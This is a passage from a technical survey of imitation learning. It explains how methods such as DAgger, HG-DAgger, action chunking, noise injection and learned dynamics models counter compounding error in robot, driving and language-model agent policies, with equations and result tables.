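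To prove this, Ross and colleagues imagine handing control from the learner to the expert at different times. Let Jₜ be the expected cost of a run in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert for the rest, so J₀ is the expert's cost and J_T is the learner's. Jₜ and Jₜ₋₁ differ only in who chooses the action at step t, in a state the learner has reached. If the learner and the expert would choose the same action there, the runs continue in the same way. If not, the expected cost rises by at most u. So Jₜ − Jₜ₋₁ is at most u times the learner's error rate at step t, and the T differences add up to at most uTε.

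DAgger is designed to make this error small. In each round, it tests the current policy on states that policy has just reached, before adding them to the training data. It then trains the next policy to best fit all the data collected so far. Under certain conditions, the average error over the rounds therefore approaches ε*, the error of the single best policy in the class on all the collected states. At least one policy must have an error on its own states no higher than this average, and the theorem applies to that policy.

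Those conditions are hard to meet. The loss has to be strongly convex, which it generally is not for neural networks, and the number of rounds has to grow roughly with uT. ε* can also be larger than the held-out error of a cloned policy, because one policy has to fit both normal behavior and recoveries. If the policy class is too small to fit both, further rounds will not help.

A task is recoverable if u is small. In the earlier task of 100 steps with ε = 0.001, suppose the expert can undo any mistake at a total cost of 2. The bound on the excess cost is then 0.2, compared with 10 for cloning. But if a wrong action sends a car over a cliff, every later step has a cost of 1 whoever is driving, so u is close to 100 and the bound is about 10 again. When u is of order T, uTε is of order T²ε and the guarantee is no better than cloning's. Super Tux Kart was a favorable test in this respect because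 the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track.

Letting the expert take over from states the learner has reached can show whether the learner's mistakes are recoverable. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) describes such a test on language-model agents that carry out tasks over many steps. The researchers chose late states where an untrained student model disagreed most with a stronger teacher model, and let the teacher continue from there. The teacher could still finish the task, and in every environment it did better than the student from the same states. These agents' mistakes therefore seem to be recoverable more often than the worst case assumes, although the test doesn't measure u for a single action.

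### How much a label may cost

If one counts complete runs, queries bring no general advantage when the expert is deterministic and realizable, since cloning already achieves the best worst-case rate. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labeled states instead. Their algorithm STAGGER is a version of DAgger that runs the current policy, picks one random state from the run, asks for one label and updates the policy. After N labels, its excess cost is at most of order

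uT · log|Π| / N

where |Π| is again the number of candidate policies. Suppose that such a label costs c times as much as one state-action pair in an ordinary demonstration. The same budget then buys cN/T complete demonstrations, and the bound for cloning is of order

RT · log|Π| / (cN)

where R is the highest possible total cost of a run. STAGGER has the better guarantee if c is well below R/u. In a task of 1,000 steps with a cost of up to 1 per step, R is 1,000. If u is 10, queries are worth considering as long as a label costs much less than 100 recorded pairs. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u is close to R and queries have no advantage in these bounds, even at the price of a recorded pair.

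Li and Zhang also compared the methods on four simulated robots, with neural networks as experts. On several tasks, STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on Ant and Hopper. The theory covers only discrete actions, but these robots have continuous ones.

Their results are more encouraging for a team that has recordings and can reach the expert briefly. In a task they construct, a few well-placed labels replace a large number of demonstrations. An agent walks along a cliff edge, where any wrong step is fatal. Sometimes the expert moves onto a safe slope, where a wrong step leads to a rest area. The expert never enters the rest area, so the recordings don't show how to leave it, and a cloned policy that slips on the slope stays trapped for the rest of the run. A learner that starts without recordings keeps falling off the cliff before it has seen much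 of the edge. With enough recordings of the edge, it can reach the rest area alive and needs only a few queries to learn how to get out.

### When the expert is a person

Human labels can be expensive and poor, partly because the person's commands don't move the machine. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that executing some of the commands doesn't solve this, because control then switches back and forth, which feels to the person like a lag in the steering. Pilots who notice that they have lost authority over an aircraft tend to overcorrect, and switching between two controllers can destabilize a system even if each is stable alone.

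DAgger also puts a partly trained policy in control of a real machine. Raising β gives the expert more control, but at β = 1 the learner never controls the machine and the method is the same as cloning. The expert has to come back after every retraining, so one labeling session before they leave the project is not enough.

In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the expert decides when to intervene. The policy drives until the expert sees it entering an unsafe situation. The expert then takes the wheel, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the actions recorded during these takeovers are added to the training data, so every label shows a recovery by someone in full control of the car.

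Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave around. Each method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labels and added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became erratic in later rounds as the learner drove more of the time. The researchers suspect the perceived lag had begun to spoil the labels. They also tried the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles, over 5,000 recorded samples per method, about a kilometer of driving for the cloned policy.

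| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

These counts are too small to rank DAgger and HG-DAgger, and the researchers themselves treat them only as a reason for further tests.

The team also used the takeovers to set a warning threshold. The policy was a group of networks, and each time the person intervened, the team recorded how much the networks' outputs disagreed. The threshold was the average of the most recent quarter of these values. In simulation, the trained policy had 12 times as many collisions per meter when it started from states above the threshold as from states below it.

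HG-DAgger works only where a person can spot danger and react in time. It also leaves the small deviations before a takeover unlabeled, so its data do not follow the learner's state distribution and DAgger's guarantee does not directly apply. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues still used it in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) to test how much compounding error matters in a simulated furniture-assembly task.

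### When the expert is a program

A program serving as the expert doesn't tire or need to feel the steering, and it can label any state that engineers can reproduce. *OPTED* (2026) uses one to train driving policies. In simulation, its teacher program starts from the state the student has reached and drives for several steps amid replayed traffic. The resulting plan becomes the label. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher model.

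Fan and Obst (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, measured what such labels can add in simulated air hockey. They trained small student networks to copy a larger teacher agent that guards a goal with a robot arm. The students first learned from 20,000 episodes played by the teacher, or about 713,000 steps. After this training, one student saved only 67.1 percent of the validation shots, even though it could see the puck throughout.

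For the correction round, five students played 4,000 episodes each, and the teacher labeled every valid step with the action it would have taken. The researchers then trained new networks from scratch on the old and new episodes together. One of these networks saved 98.7 percent, up from 67.1 percent for the earlier network with the same design and random seed. The teacher saved 99.6 percent in a separate test without tracking loss. Since the new network had twice as many episodes to learn from, some of the gain may have come from the extra data alone.

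Fan and Obst also measured the distance from each history of observations to the nearest one in the training data. The 95th percentile of this distance was 16.8 times as large for a student's own runs as for held-out runs by the teacher. That figure comes from a separate run, so it doesn't describe the student that saved 67.1 percent. Only a program could realistically provide labels on this scale, because a person labeling one step per second would need about 200 hours for 713,000 steps.

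Language models that fix software bugs drift in a similar way. Such an agent reads the whole history of its run before each step, so its state includes its own earlier commands and reasoning. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a second model to turn these histories into vectors and compared the students' with the expert's at each turn. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30 and then grew more slowly, even though the students had learned by cloning this expert. Random subsets of the expert's runs stayed close together. The distance may partly reflect harmless differences in style, so the effect on performance is more important evidence.

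To correct the drift, the researchers let the student begin a task, switched to the expert at a random turn up to turn 30, and let the expert finish. They call such a run an on-policy expert correction. Unlike a label for a single turn, it ends in a complete solution that unit tests can check. They kept only runs that passed the tests and had no long repetitive loops, and trained the student only on the expert's part of each run.

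The larger student had 32 billion parameters. The table shows how many of the 500 real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified this student fixed.

| Training runs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting student | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| Corrections, also trained on the student's part | 31.8% |
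| Corrections, repetitive runs left in | 36.4% |

With a similar number of runs, the equal mix solved 23 more tasks than 2,000 expert runs alone, a relative gain of 13 percent. Each score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the true gain could be considerably smaller or larger. Also training on the student's part lowered the score by more than this gain. The student's runs are therefore useful for the states they reach, but copying its actions there can be harmful. For a smaller student with 7 billion parameters, leaving out the student's part made no difference. The method has no guarantee like DAgger's, because part of each history comes from the expert.

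Repeated rounds may not always be necessary. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) collected a language model's runs only once, before training. This used less computation than the usual practice of collecting new runs throughout training and sometimes gave higher accuracy, but a teacher still had to score the runs.

*Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) replaces the expert with a generative model trained on the fixed demonstrations, and uses the model's actions as labels in the states that the student visits. The paper claims that the student inherits DAgger's resistance to covariate shift without an interactive expert. This is doubtful in general, because outside the demonstrated states the model extrapolates from the same recordings that the student already has, while a real expert would add new information. The method also trains the student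 by reinforcement learning in the environment, which provides new information and could account for much of any improvement.

### When the student is smaller than the teacher

Guarantees for both cloning and DAgger commonly assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, but distillation often uses a student too small to do this. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, show that expert queries allow a weaker assumption. The learner only needs to be able to represent the expert's value function, which gives the expected total reward for taking a given action in a given state and having the expert act from then on. This function can be much simpler than the policy, for example when the expert chooses arbitrarily between equally good actions.

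Their algorithm, OVI, builds the policy one time step at a time. The states at step t depend only on the policies for earlier steps, so OVI can fix those policies, collect expert labels at step t, and then choose a policy that does well there under every value function consistent with its assumptions. With demonstrations alone, no algorithm can succeed in general under this weaker assumption, because the data it needs grow with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy class. This is a second reason to query the expert. The first came from the hard regime, where the expert never visits some states that the learner reaches.

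In simulated control tasks, each method received either 10 demonstrations or 10 rounds of queries, and results were averaged over 50 random seeds. OVI outperformed cloning and DAgger, by the widest margin when the student's network was much narrower than the expert's. OVI's guarantee allows the number of queries to grow with the fifth power of the horizon, so it does not help in setting a labeling budget.

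### What each family of methods needs

Adversarial imitation needs many runs of the learner but no labels. It trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's behavior from the expert's and rewards the learner for fooling it. *TAD* (2026) applies this idea to robot policies that take camera images and verbal instructions, with all of the teacher's runs recorded in advance. The learner's own runs cannot fully replace demonstrations. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) proves separate lower limits on how many of these runs and how many demonstrations a learner needs in the worst case.

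The table lists what each family of methods needs besides the original demonstrations. ALICE is the simulator-based family of algorithms from Spencer and colleagues. MILO trains the imitating policy inside a learned dynamics model and steers it away from states where the model's predictions are uncertain.

| Family | Expert after recording | Real trials | Simulator | Supplementary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
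| Behavior cloning, with any form of policy | No | No | No | No |
| Computed recovery examples, such as shifted images | No | No | No | No |
| Noise added while the expert records | No, but the team must plan it before recording | No | No | No |
| DAgger, STAGGER, OVI | Yes, to label the learner's states | Yes, unless there is a simulator | Can replace real trials | No |
| HG-DAgger | Yes, to watch and take over | Yes, unless there is a simulator | Can replace real trials | No |
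| On-policy expert corrections | Yes, to finish the learner's runs | Yes, unless there is a simulator | Can replace real trials | No |
| Adversarial imitation | No | Yes, many, unless there is a simulator | Can replace real trials | No |
| ALICE | No | No | Yes, an accurate one | No |
| Imitation in a learned dynamics model, such as MILO | No | No | No | Yes, unless the demonstrations already have broad coverage |
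| Reweighting of mixed-quality data | No | No | No | Yes |
| Run-time guard | No, but a person or backup controller must be able to take over | Useful for setting the threshold | Useful for setting the threshold | No |

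## Changing the policy's form and adding recovery examples

Before building a full dynamics model, an engineer can try three measures that take less work: changing what the policy outputs, adding a term to its training loss, or adding examples of recovery to the data. The first two can stop deviations from growing, but they leave the recordings unchanged and so add no information about what the expert would have done in a new state. Recovery examples add this information if their labels are right.

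### Predicting several actions at once

An ordinary policy outputs one action per observation. With action chunking, the policy predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot executes some or all of them before the policy uses a new observation. For example, the policy might predict 15 actions, of which the robot executes six. At ten actions per second, the robot then moves for 0.6 seconds without feedback. According to Zeng and colleagues, leading systems run without feedback for as long as half a second to a second.

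Two methods from 2023, ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) and Diffusion Policy, made chunking common in robotics. A diffusion policy generates each chunk by removing noise from random numbers. In training, the engineer takes a recorded chunk A and mixes it with random noise z,

Aₖ = αₖA + σₖz

where k is the noise level and αₖ and σₖ set the proportions. A network receives Aₖ, k and the current observation, and learns to predict z. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted noise in several steps, ten in the experiments by Zeng's group, until a clean chunk remains.

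A diffusion policy helps when the expert is inconsistent. If the expert passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, a policy trained on squared error learns the average and drives into the obstacle. A diffusion policy can pick one side at random. But it learns from the same expert states as any other cloned policy, so it also extrapolates outside them.

### When chunking contains errors

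The exponential lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues doesn't cover chunked policies, because it assumes that the policy reacts smoothly to the current state at every step, and most of a chunked policy's actions depend on an older state. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference can be enough to remove the exponential growth.

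The one-number system from earlier shows how. Its next state is s′ = 0.5s + a, the expert plays a = 0, and the cloned policy has learned a = 0.7s, so a deviation grows by 20 percent per step. Suppose the policy now outputs chunks of actions that fit the recordings, in which the state halves at every step. From state s, it plans the actions 0.7s, 0.35s, 0.175s and so on. The first action still pushes the state to 1.2s. The later actions shrink regardless of the actual state, and because the system halves the state at each step before adding the action, the state falls to 0.95s, then 0.65s, then 0.41s.

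| Actions executed per chunk | Deviation multiplied per chunk by | A deviation of 0.01 after 48 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 63 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.41 | less than 0.000001 |

The policy's implicit forecast is wrong here, since its own action of 0.7s doesn't let the state halve. The theorem allows this. It requires three things:

- The real system is stable when left alone, in the strong sense defined earlier: the effect of any disturbance dies away at least as fast as Bρᵗ, with ρ < 1.
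- The policy's action changes with the state at a limited rate L.
- Each chunk is what the policy would do under some dynamics, right or wrong, that it stabilizes equally well.

A short calculation shows why these conditions suffice. Take two runs whose states differ by d at the start of a chunk of ℓ actions. The initial difference decays to at most Bρˡd by the end. The two chunks also contain different actions, but under the forecast dynamics this difference fades as well. The states at the end of the chunk therefore differ by at most

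(Bρˡ + ℓLB²ρˡ⁻¹) · d

The superscript l stands for ℓ. When ℓ is large enough, the factor in front of d falls below 1, so deviations shrink from chunk to chunk. The necessary length grows only with the logarithm of L and B, divided by log(1/ρ), so short chunks are often enough.

Under these conditions, the closed-loop error is at most a constant times the held-out error, and the constant does not depend on the horizon T. The closed-loop error is the squared distance at each step between the policy's run and the expert's run from the same start, capped at 1 and summed over the run. The guarantee depends on how many actions the policy executes from each chunk, so predicting long chunks and executing only the first action does not remove the exponential growth in error.

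The first condition rules out many systems. If the next state is s′ = 1.5s + a, an error in the first action of a ten-step chunk grows 38-fold before the policy gets new feedback. Zhang and colleagues found that naive chunking performed very poorly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is unstable without feedback.

They argue that robot arms usually meet the condition if the policy commands hand positions, because a fast low-level controller then pulls the arm towards each commanded position. This is convincing for the arm itself, but taken literally, the condition covers the whole state, including loose objects. If a cup stands one centimeter further left in one run than in another, and the same arm movements miss it in both, the cup's positions still differ by one centimeter afterwards. A guarantee for the arm's path therefore does not ensure that the gripper closes around the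 cup.

The third condition is also an assumption. Ordinary training does not enforce it, and Zhang's group names it as a limitation.

The expert in the main experiment was a policy trained on a simulated task in which a robot hangs up a tool. Learners trained on 100 of its runs succeeded far more often when they executed slightly longer chunks of actions. Hidden information cannot explain this improvement, because the expert saw the full state and acted deterministically. The prediction length mattered much less.

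### Memory as a rival explanation

Chunking may also help for a reason unrelated to compounding error. Human experts remember what they have been doing, while most robot policies see only the last one or two camera frames. If a person pauses for ten frames before grasping, those frames look nearly identical, and the recorded action is to stay still in about nine of them. A policy that always outputs the most common action will never grasp. A chunk that covers the whole pause and the start of the grasp avoids this problem.

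Zeng's group tested this explanation in August 2026 with diffusion policies that saw two frames and predicted 15 actions. They varied the execution length from 1 to 15 actions and ran 500 episodes for each setting and checkpoint. The four simulated tasks were assembling a table leg, pushing a T-shaped block, inserting a gear and doing kitchen chores. With human demonstrations, success peaked at an intermediate execution length on every task. With demonstrations from a memoryless expert, whose action depended only on what the policy could see, executing one action at a time worked best. When they added pauses, hidden plans and repeated alignment movements to the scripted table-leg expert, the intermediate peak returned.

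They then used HG-DAgger, in which an expert takes over from a failing policy, to measure the role of compounding error. If long chunks help mainly by limiting compounding error, then teaching the policy to recover should help short execution lengths most and move the best execution length towards 1. For each of five execution lengths, the team ran the table-leg policy until it had failed 50 times. A person marked the moment each run went wrong, the simulator returned to that moment, and the scripted expert finished the task. The team then added 40 of these corrections to the training data. They ran three rounds of this process for both the memoryless expert and the one with hidden memory, which meant marking 1,500 failures by hand.

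The optimum did not move noticeably for the expert with memory and moved only slightly for the memoryless one. Zeng and colleagues conclude that compounding error matters, but much less than the expert's memory does.

The HG-DAgger test is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The researchers acknowledge that corrections from an expert with hidden memory contain the same ambiguity as the original demonstrations, so the corrections could not have removed it. With 200 demonstrations from the memoryless expert, the best execution length was already 1, which left little room for it to shift.

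In a more informative second test, they varied the amount of data. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the memoryless expert did best when it executed four actions at a time. Beyond 200 demonstrations, more data changed the best number of actions only slightly. Chunking therefore seems to counter compounding error mainly when data are scarce. This could also explain the result of Zhang's group, whose learners had 100 runs. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the result could also come from discarding failed runs, because the expert in Zhang's study succeeded only about 70 percent of the time, and removing failures can make a memoryless expert look as if it used hidden information.

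If memory is the main problem, the policy could see more past frames instead. With 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task, the best execution length fell from six actions to one or two when the policy saw 16 or 20 frames rather than 2. This was also tested on two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a barely larger bag. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

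| Frames seen | Actions executed | Pill | Paper slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |
| 12 | 2 | 75% | 75% |

The best long-view policy beat the best short-view policy by three trials out of 20 on the first task and by one on the second, so these results are only suggestive. In simulation, with 1,000 scripted demonstrations, the long-view policy reached 93.2 percent and the short-view policy 90.6 percent. That gap is about one and a half standard errors, so it is also inconclusive.

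Longer views can also hurt a policy by letting it infer its own previous actions and rely on them, as with the braking car in the first section. In one version of the block-pushing task, performance fell substantially as the view grew, and the researchers suspect this is why. Long-view policies were also sensitive to when training stopped. On the pill task, the last saved network did up to 40 percent worse than an earlier one.

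A team that can run trials should measure success at several execution lengths, which requires no retraining. Otherwise, it has to choose a length based on what it knows about the system. Longer execution is reasonable for a position-controlled arm with few demonstrations, but dangerous for a drone.

### Penalizing unstable policies

*Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty to behavior cloning for unstable policies, under which small deviations from the demonstrations would grow.

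They separate the robot's own state s from the state y of everything around it, such as the puck in air hockey. Let z be a small deviation of both from a demonstrated state. To a first approximation, it changes over time as ż = Az. The matrix A combines the dynamics of the robot and its surroundings with the slopes of the policy. Its eigenvalues give the growth rates of deviations, and a deviation dies out if all of them have negative real parts. The training loss is therefore

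Σ [ ‖π(s, y) − a‖² + λ Σᵢ max(0, Re σᵢ) ]

where the outer sum runs over the recorded pairs, the σᵢ are the eigenvalues of A at each pair, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The one-number example moves in discrete steps, so the corresponding requirement is that 0.5 plus the policy's slope lie between −1 and 1. The learned slope of 0.7 violates this requirement and the safer slope of 0.3 satisfies it, so the penalty favors the safer slope, although the recordings alone do not determine which to choose. The penalty can be used here because the engineer has supplied the dynamics, which the learner in the exponential lower bound does not know.

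Usually an engineer knows the robot's dynamics but not those of its surroundings. Mehta's group then uses only the part of A that describes the robot. They require its own deviations to die out (a block A₁ of the matrix) and keep its response to changes in the surroundings small (a block A₂). If the surroundings never differ from the recorded ones by more than b, they show that, once the effect of any initial deviation has died out, the robot's deviation at time t is at most

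(‖A₂‖ · b / ‖A₁‖) · (e^(‖A₁‖t) − 1)

This bound grows exponentially with time even for a stable robot, so it is nearly useless for long runs. It is also much looser than necessary. With A₁ = −1, A₂ = 1 and b = 0.01, the bound at t = 10 is 220, but solving the same equation directly gives a deviation of no more than 0.01.

A small A₂ also means that the robot hardly reacts to its surroundings, such as the puck it has to block in air hockey. The cloning term has to counteract this. Mehta and colleagues describe a similar conflict in the version with full dynamics, where a stable robot may come to rest near a demonstrated state instead of continuing the task. In simulations and in an air-hockey game that people taught to a robot arm, they found Stable-BC more robust than the methods they compared it with.

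The method needs no real trials, simulator or extra data, but it does need an accurate model of the robot. Its guarantee also covers only small deviations around demonstrated states, and stable eigenvalues at each moment do not ensure that deviations shrink along a trajectory. Returning to the demonstrations also does not help if the right response is something else, such as picking up a dropped object.

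### Noise while the expert is recording

A team that has not yet recorded its demonstrations can collect recovery examples by adding random noise to the expert's commands before the robot executes them. The noise makes the robot drift, the expert corrects it, and the recording pairs each state with the command the expert intended.

In *DART* (2017), Laskey, Lee and colleagues try to match the added noise to the errors that the trained policy will make, so that the expert visits the states the policy will reach. After a first batch of demonstrations, they train a policy and compare its actions with the expert's on the recorded states. If the policy errs mainly in one direction, they put most of the next batch's noise in that direction. They then rescale the noise to the total error they expect from the final policy, record another batch and repeat. The learner never controls the robot, but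 the expert has to give demonstrations over several rounds.

Their theory bounds the effect of covariate shift. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the policy's total error on its own runs differs from its error on the noisy expert's runs by at most

T · √(D/2)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the two distributions of runs are. They prove that adding Gaussian noise to a deterministic expert always reduces D if the policy makes errors. This says little about how much noise to use, because without noise D is infinite as soon as the policy ever deviates. The bound is also empty once D reaches 2, since a run of T steps cannot have a total error above T.

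The experiments are better evidence. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5 percent during data collection, while the policies that DAgger ran earned 80 percent less than the expert. When four people taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART improved performance over plain cloning by 62 percent on average. Laskey and colleagues note that noise doesn't help if the policy can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data. Their theory also assumes that the noise doesn't change how the expert behaves, which may not be true of a person.

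Zhang and colleagues found that a single round with a fixed level of noise can be enough. They record some demonstrations without noise and the rest with equal noise in every action direction. Suppose the expert stabilizes the system, the dynamics and policies are smooth, and the noise level σ is below a limit set by that smoothness. If half of the runs are noisy, the closed-loop error is then at most of order

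T/σ² · (held-out error on the mixed data)

There is no exponential term, even if the system is unstable when left alone.

Noise works here because it enters the system the same way the policy's errors do. It pushes the state furthest in the directions where errors would grow quickly, so the expert demonstrates the most corrections there. In the earlier pair of systems, which look identical as long as x = 0, noise that shifts x to 0.1 while y is 0 makes the expert choose a₁ = −0.15 in system 1 and a₁ = 0.0875 in system 2.

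If the log stores the noisy command that the robot executed instead of the one the expert intended, the policy learns the noise as well. Zhang's group tested both on HalfCheetah, with noise of about 0.4 on actions that range from −1 to 1. Training on the executed commands ruined performance, while training on the intended commands improved it. They also prove that using only noisy runs can leave an error that more data do not remove, because these runs drift away from the path the expert would normally follow. In their experiments, one round of fixed noise did about as well as DAgger and DART.

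Noise is harder to combine with chunking because the later actions in a recorded chunk respond to disturbances that happened after the chunk began, which the policy cannot predict from its first observation. When Zeng's group added noise on the table-leg task, moderate levels raised success at some execution lengths but did not clearly change which length worked best.

### Computing recoveries after the expert has left

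Once the recordings are fixed, any recovery example has to come from a calculation. Mehta and colleagues cite work by Ke and others that learns a dynamics model from the demonstrations and uses it to generate new pairs of states and actions. CCIL is a method of this type. In outline, it works in three steps:

1. Fit a dynamics model to the recorded transitions, and limit how sharply its predictions can change near the data.
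2. Take a recorded transition from state s under action a to the next state g. Search for a nearby state s̃ and action ã from which the model also predicts g.
3. Add s̃ to the training data with ã as its label, and clone a policy from the enlarged set.

The procedure uses only the demonstrations, and it depends on local smoothness. Suppose the model predicts the change in state over one step, and its error at the recorded pair (s, a) is e. Suppose also that the real change varies with state and action at a rate of at most K, and the predicted change at a rate of at most M. At a distance d from the recorded pair, the model's error is then at most

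e + (K + M) · d

With e = 0.001, K = M = 0.1 and d = 0.01, a robot that starts up to 0.01 off the path and follows the synthetic label lands within 0.003 of the demonstrated state.

This argument fails near contact, where K can be very large. A fingertip just short of a cup moves freely, but a millimeter further on it pushes the cup. If K is 5, the bound for the same distance is 0.052, more than five times the original deviation. The problem can't show up in the model's predictions, because the limit in step 1 forces them to be smooth even where the real dynamics are not.

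Labels can also be wrong in a smooth system if the demonstrations are too narrow. In system 1, x is always 0 in the recordings, so they contain no information about how x affects its own next value. Even if the engineer knows exactly what the actions do, a fit that favors smooth functions is likely to set the effect of x to zero, when the true coefficient is 1.5. The synthetic labels then contain no correction for x, and a policy that follows them lets x grow by 50 percent per step. This kind of error is more dangerous when the dynamics are unstable, because deviations grow if the policy does nothing.

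A label can also direct the policy back to the demonstrations along a path the expert would not take. Suppose a car has drifted behind a parked truck that the expert passed on the left. The straight path to the nearest demonstrated state may run through the truck. A model trained on recordings without collisions may not predict that the truck blocks the way.

Policies that work from camera images need a picture of the displaced position as well as a label. *Diffusion Meets DAgger* (2024) uses a diffusion model to generate what a camera on the robot's hand would see from slightly off the demonstrated path. The label is the movement that takes the hand back, computed from the known displacement, so unlike DAgger, the method needs no expert to label the new images. It replaces the geometric formula in Pomerleau's image shifting with a learned image generator. It works best while the hand moves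 through free space. If a real displacement would have knocked the object over, a picture with the object still upright shows a situation that cannot occur, and its label is useless.

### Checking recoveries in a simulator

A simulator can test whether a synthetic recovery is physically possible. Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, use one to turn a single human demonstration into thousands of training runs for a two-armed robot. Their method, PGDG, first moves the object to new starting positions and shifts the demonstrated hand movements with it. It then repeats the following steps:

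1. Sample variations of the whole movement and run each from start to finish in the simulator.
2. Keep the runs that complete the task, and score them by how much time they spend at a useful distance from the demonstration, neither almost on it nor at the edge of failure.
3. Remove near-duplicates, and sample the next round around the remaining runs.

After five rounds, the method picks the riskiest states in the selected runs and searches for a better short sequence of actions from each. The search penalizes sequences that do not lead to success when the rest of the run continues as before.

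The researchers compared this dataset with one made only by shifting the demonstrated movement along with the object. Three tasks each required rotating a large cardboard box about a different axis, and the fourth required passing a bar. Each simulated result comes from 40 runs of an ACT policy.

| Task | Shifted movements only | PGDG |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate box, roll | 45% | 78% |
| Rotate box, pitch | 38% | 93% |
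| Rotate box, yaw | 70% | 97% |
| Pass bar | 68% | 90% |

On the real robot, success on the pitch task rose from 35 to 82 percent over 40 trials. The shifted movements do worst on this task because the box flips in less than half a second. Shifting the hands preserves the original timing, but a difference of a few millimeters can make a hand touch the box too early or too late, and the low-level controller has no time to correct it. Without the step that removes near-duplicates, adding more synthetic runs did not reliably help, because the runs concentrated on a few easy solutions.

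The labels still contain the simulator's errors. Most failures on the real robot happened because the box slipped. Cardboard gives way under pressure, while the simulated box was rigid. The success test for the box tasks also checks only the final angle, so a run that would crush a real box can count as a good example. Because the method searches near one demonstration, it will not find a different and better way to do the task.

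A team can check synthetic labels before training on them, even without a simulator. It holds out some demonstrations, generates labels from the rest, and looks for synthetic states close to states in the held-out runs. It can then compare the synthetic action with what the expert did in the nearby state. If the two disagree mainly around contact, the team can drop the labels near contact and keep the others. If the demonstrations are so similar that no synthetic state has a match, the team has no evidence that its labels are right. The recordings are also likely too narrow for the dynamics model that produced the labels.

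## Training inside a learned dynamics model with an uncertainty penalty

CCIL uses a learned dynamics model one step at a time to find an action that leads back to a demonstrated state. A team can also let the policy act inside such a model for many steps. The policy then reaches states that the recordings don't contain, and the team can train it on the model's predictions there. This requires no expert queries or real trials, but the policy learns the wrong behavior in states where those predictions are wrong.

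*Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (Henaff, Canziani and LeCun, 2019) proposed a method called MPUR to limit this damage. The method fits a dynamics model to recorded traffic, freezes it, and lets a policy drive in it. It then trains the policy to lower both a driving cost and a penalty that rises as the model's predictions become more uncertain.

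### A traffic model from 45 minutes of video

The recordings come from cameras on a 30-story building above Interstate 80 in the San Francisco Bay Area. They cover six lanes and an on-ramp during three 15-minute periods, as traffic went from free-flowing to congested. Tracking each vehicle through the video gave 5,596 trajectories with about 2 million transitions. Training used 80 percent of the trajectories, validation 10 percent and testing 10 percent.

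The driving data doesn't include steering or pedal measurements, so Henaff and colleagues inferred each driver's actions from how the car's speed and direction changed between frames. Each state consists of the car's position and velocity and a small overhead image of the lane markings, the neighboring cars and the car itself. Both the dynamics model and the policy receive the last 20 states.

These inputs don't determine what happens next, since the driver ahead may or may not brake. A model trained on squared error with only these inputs predicts an average of the possible futures, and its pictures get blurrier the further ahead it predicts. Henaff's group therefore added a random vector z, which stands for everything that the past and the action leave open:

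ŝₜ₊₁ = f(s₁…sₜ, aₜ, zₜ)

During training, a second network q receives the true next state and proposes a distribution for z that helps f predict that state. The loss for one transition is

‖sₜ₊₁ − f(s₁…sₜ, aₜ, zₜ)‖² + β · D(q ‖ p)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p is a fixed Gaussian distribution and β is a weight. The second term keeps q's proposals close to plain noise. After training, one can therefore draw z from p, without knowing the future, and get a plausible next state. Different draws produce different futures, and the pictures stay sharp.

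### Why a fixed dataset never corrects an over-optimistic model

A network's predictions are more or less arbitrary outside the region its training data cover. If a prediction there is too pessimistic, the policy avoids that region, which does little harm. If it is too optimistic, training steers the policy toward that region, because training searches for actions with a low predicted cost. The policy then scores well in the model by using the model's errors, which is called model exploitation.

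Searching for the policy with the lowest predicted cost makes even unbiased model errors dangerous. Suppose that 1,000 candidate policies all have a true cost of 0.5, and that the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The policy that looks best will have a predicted cost of about 0.18. Searching through more candidates would lower that prediction further, but the true cost would still be 0.5.

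Henaff and colleagues point out that the problem corrects itself if the agent can act in the real environment. The agent goes where the model is too optimistic and does worse than predicted, and the new data correct the model. With a fixed dataset, the policy's predicted outcomes are never checked against real ones, so the error persists throughout training. Held-out transitions don't reveal it either, because they come from the same drivers as the training data.

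### The objective and the penalty

Training the policy repeats three steps:

1. Take a short sequence of real states from the training recordings.
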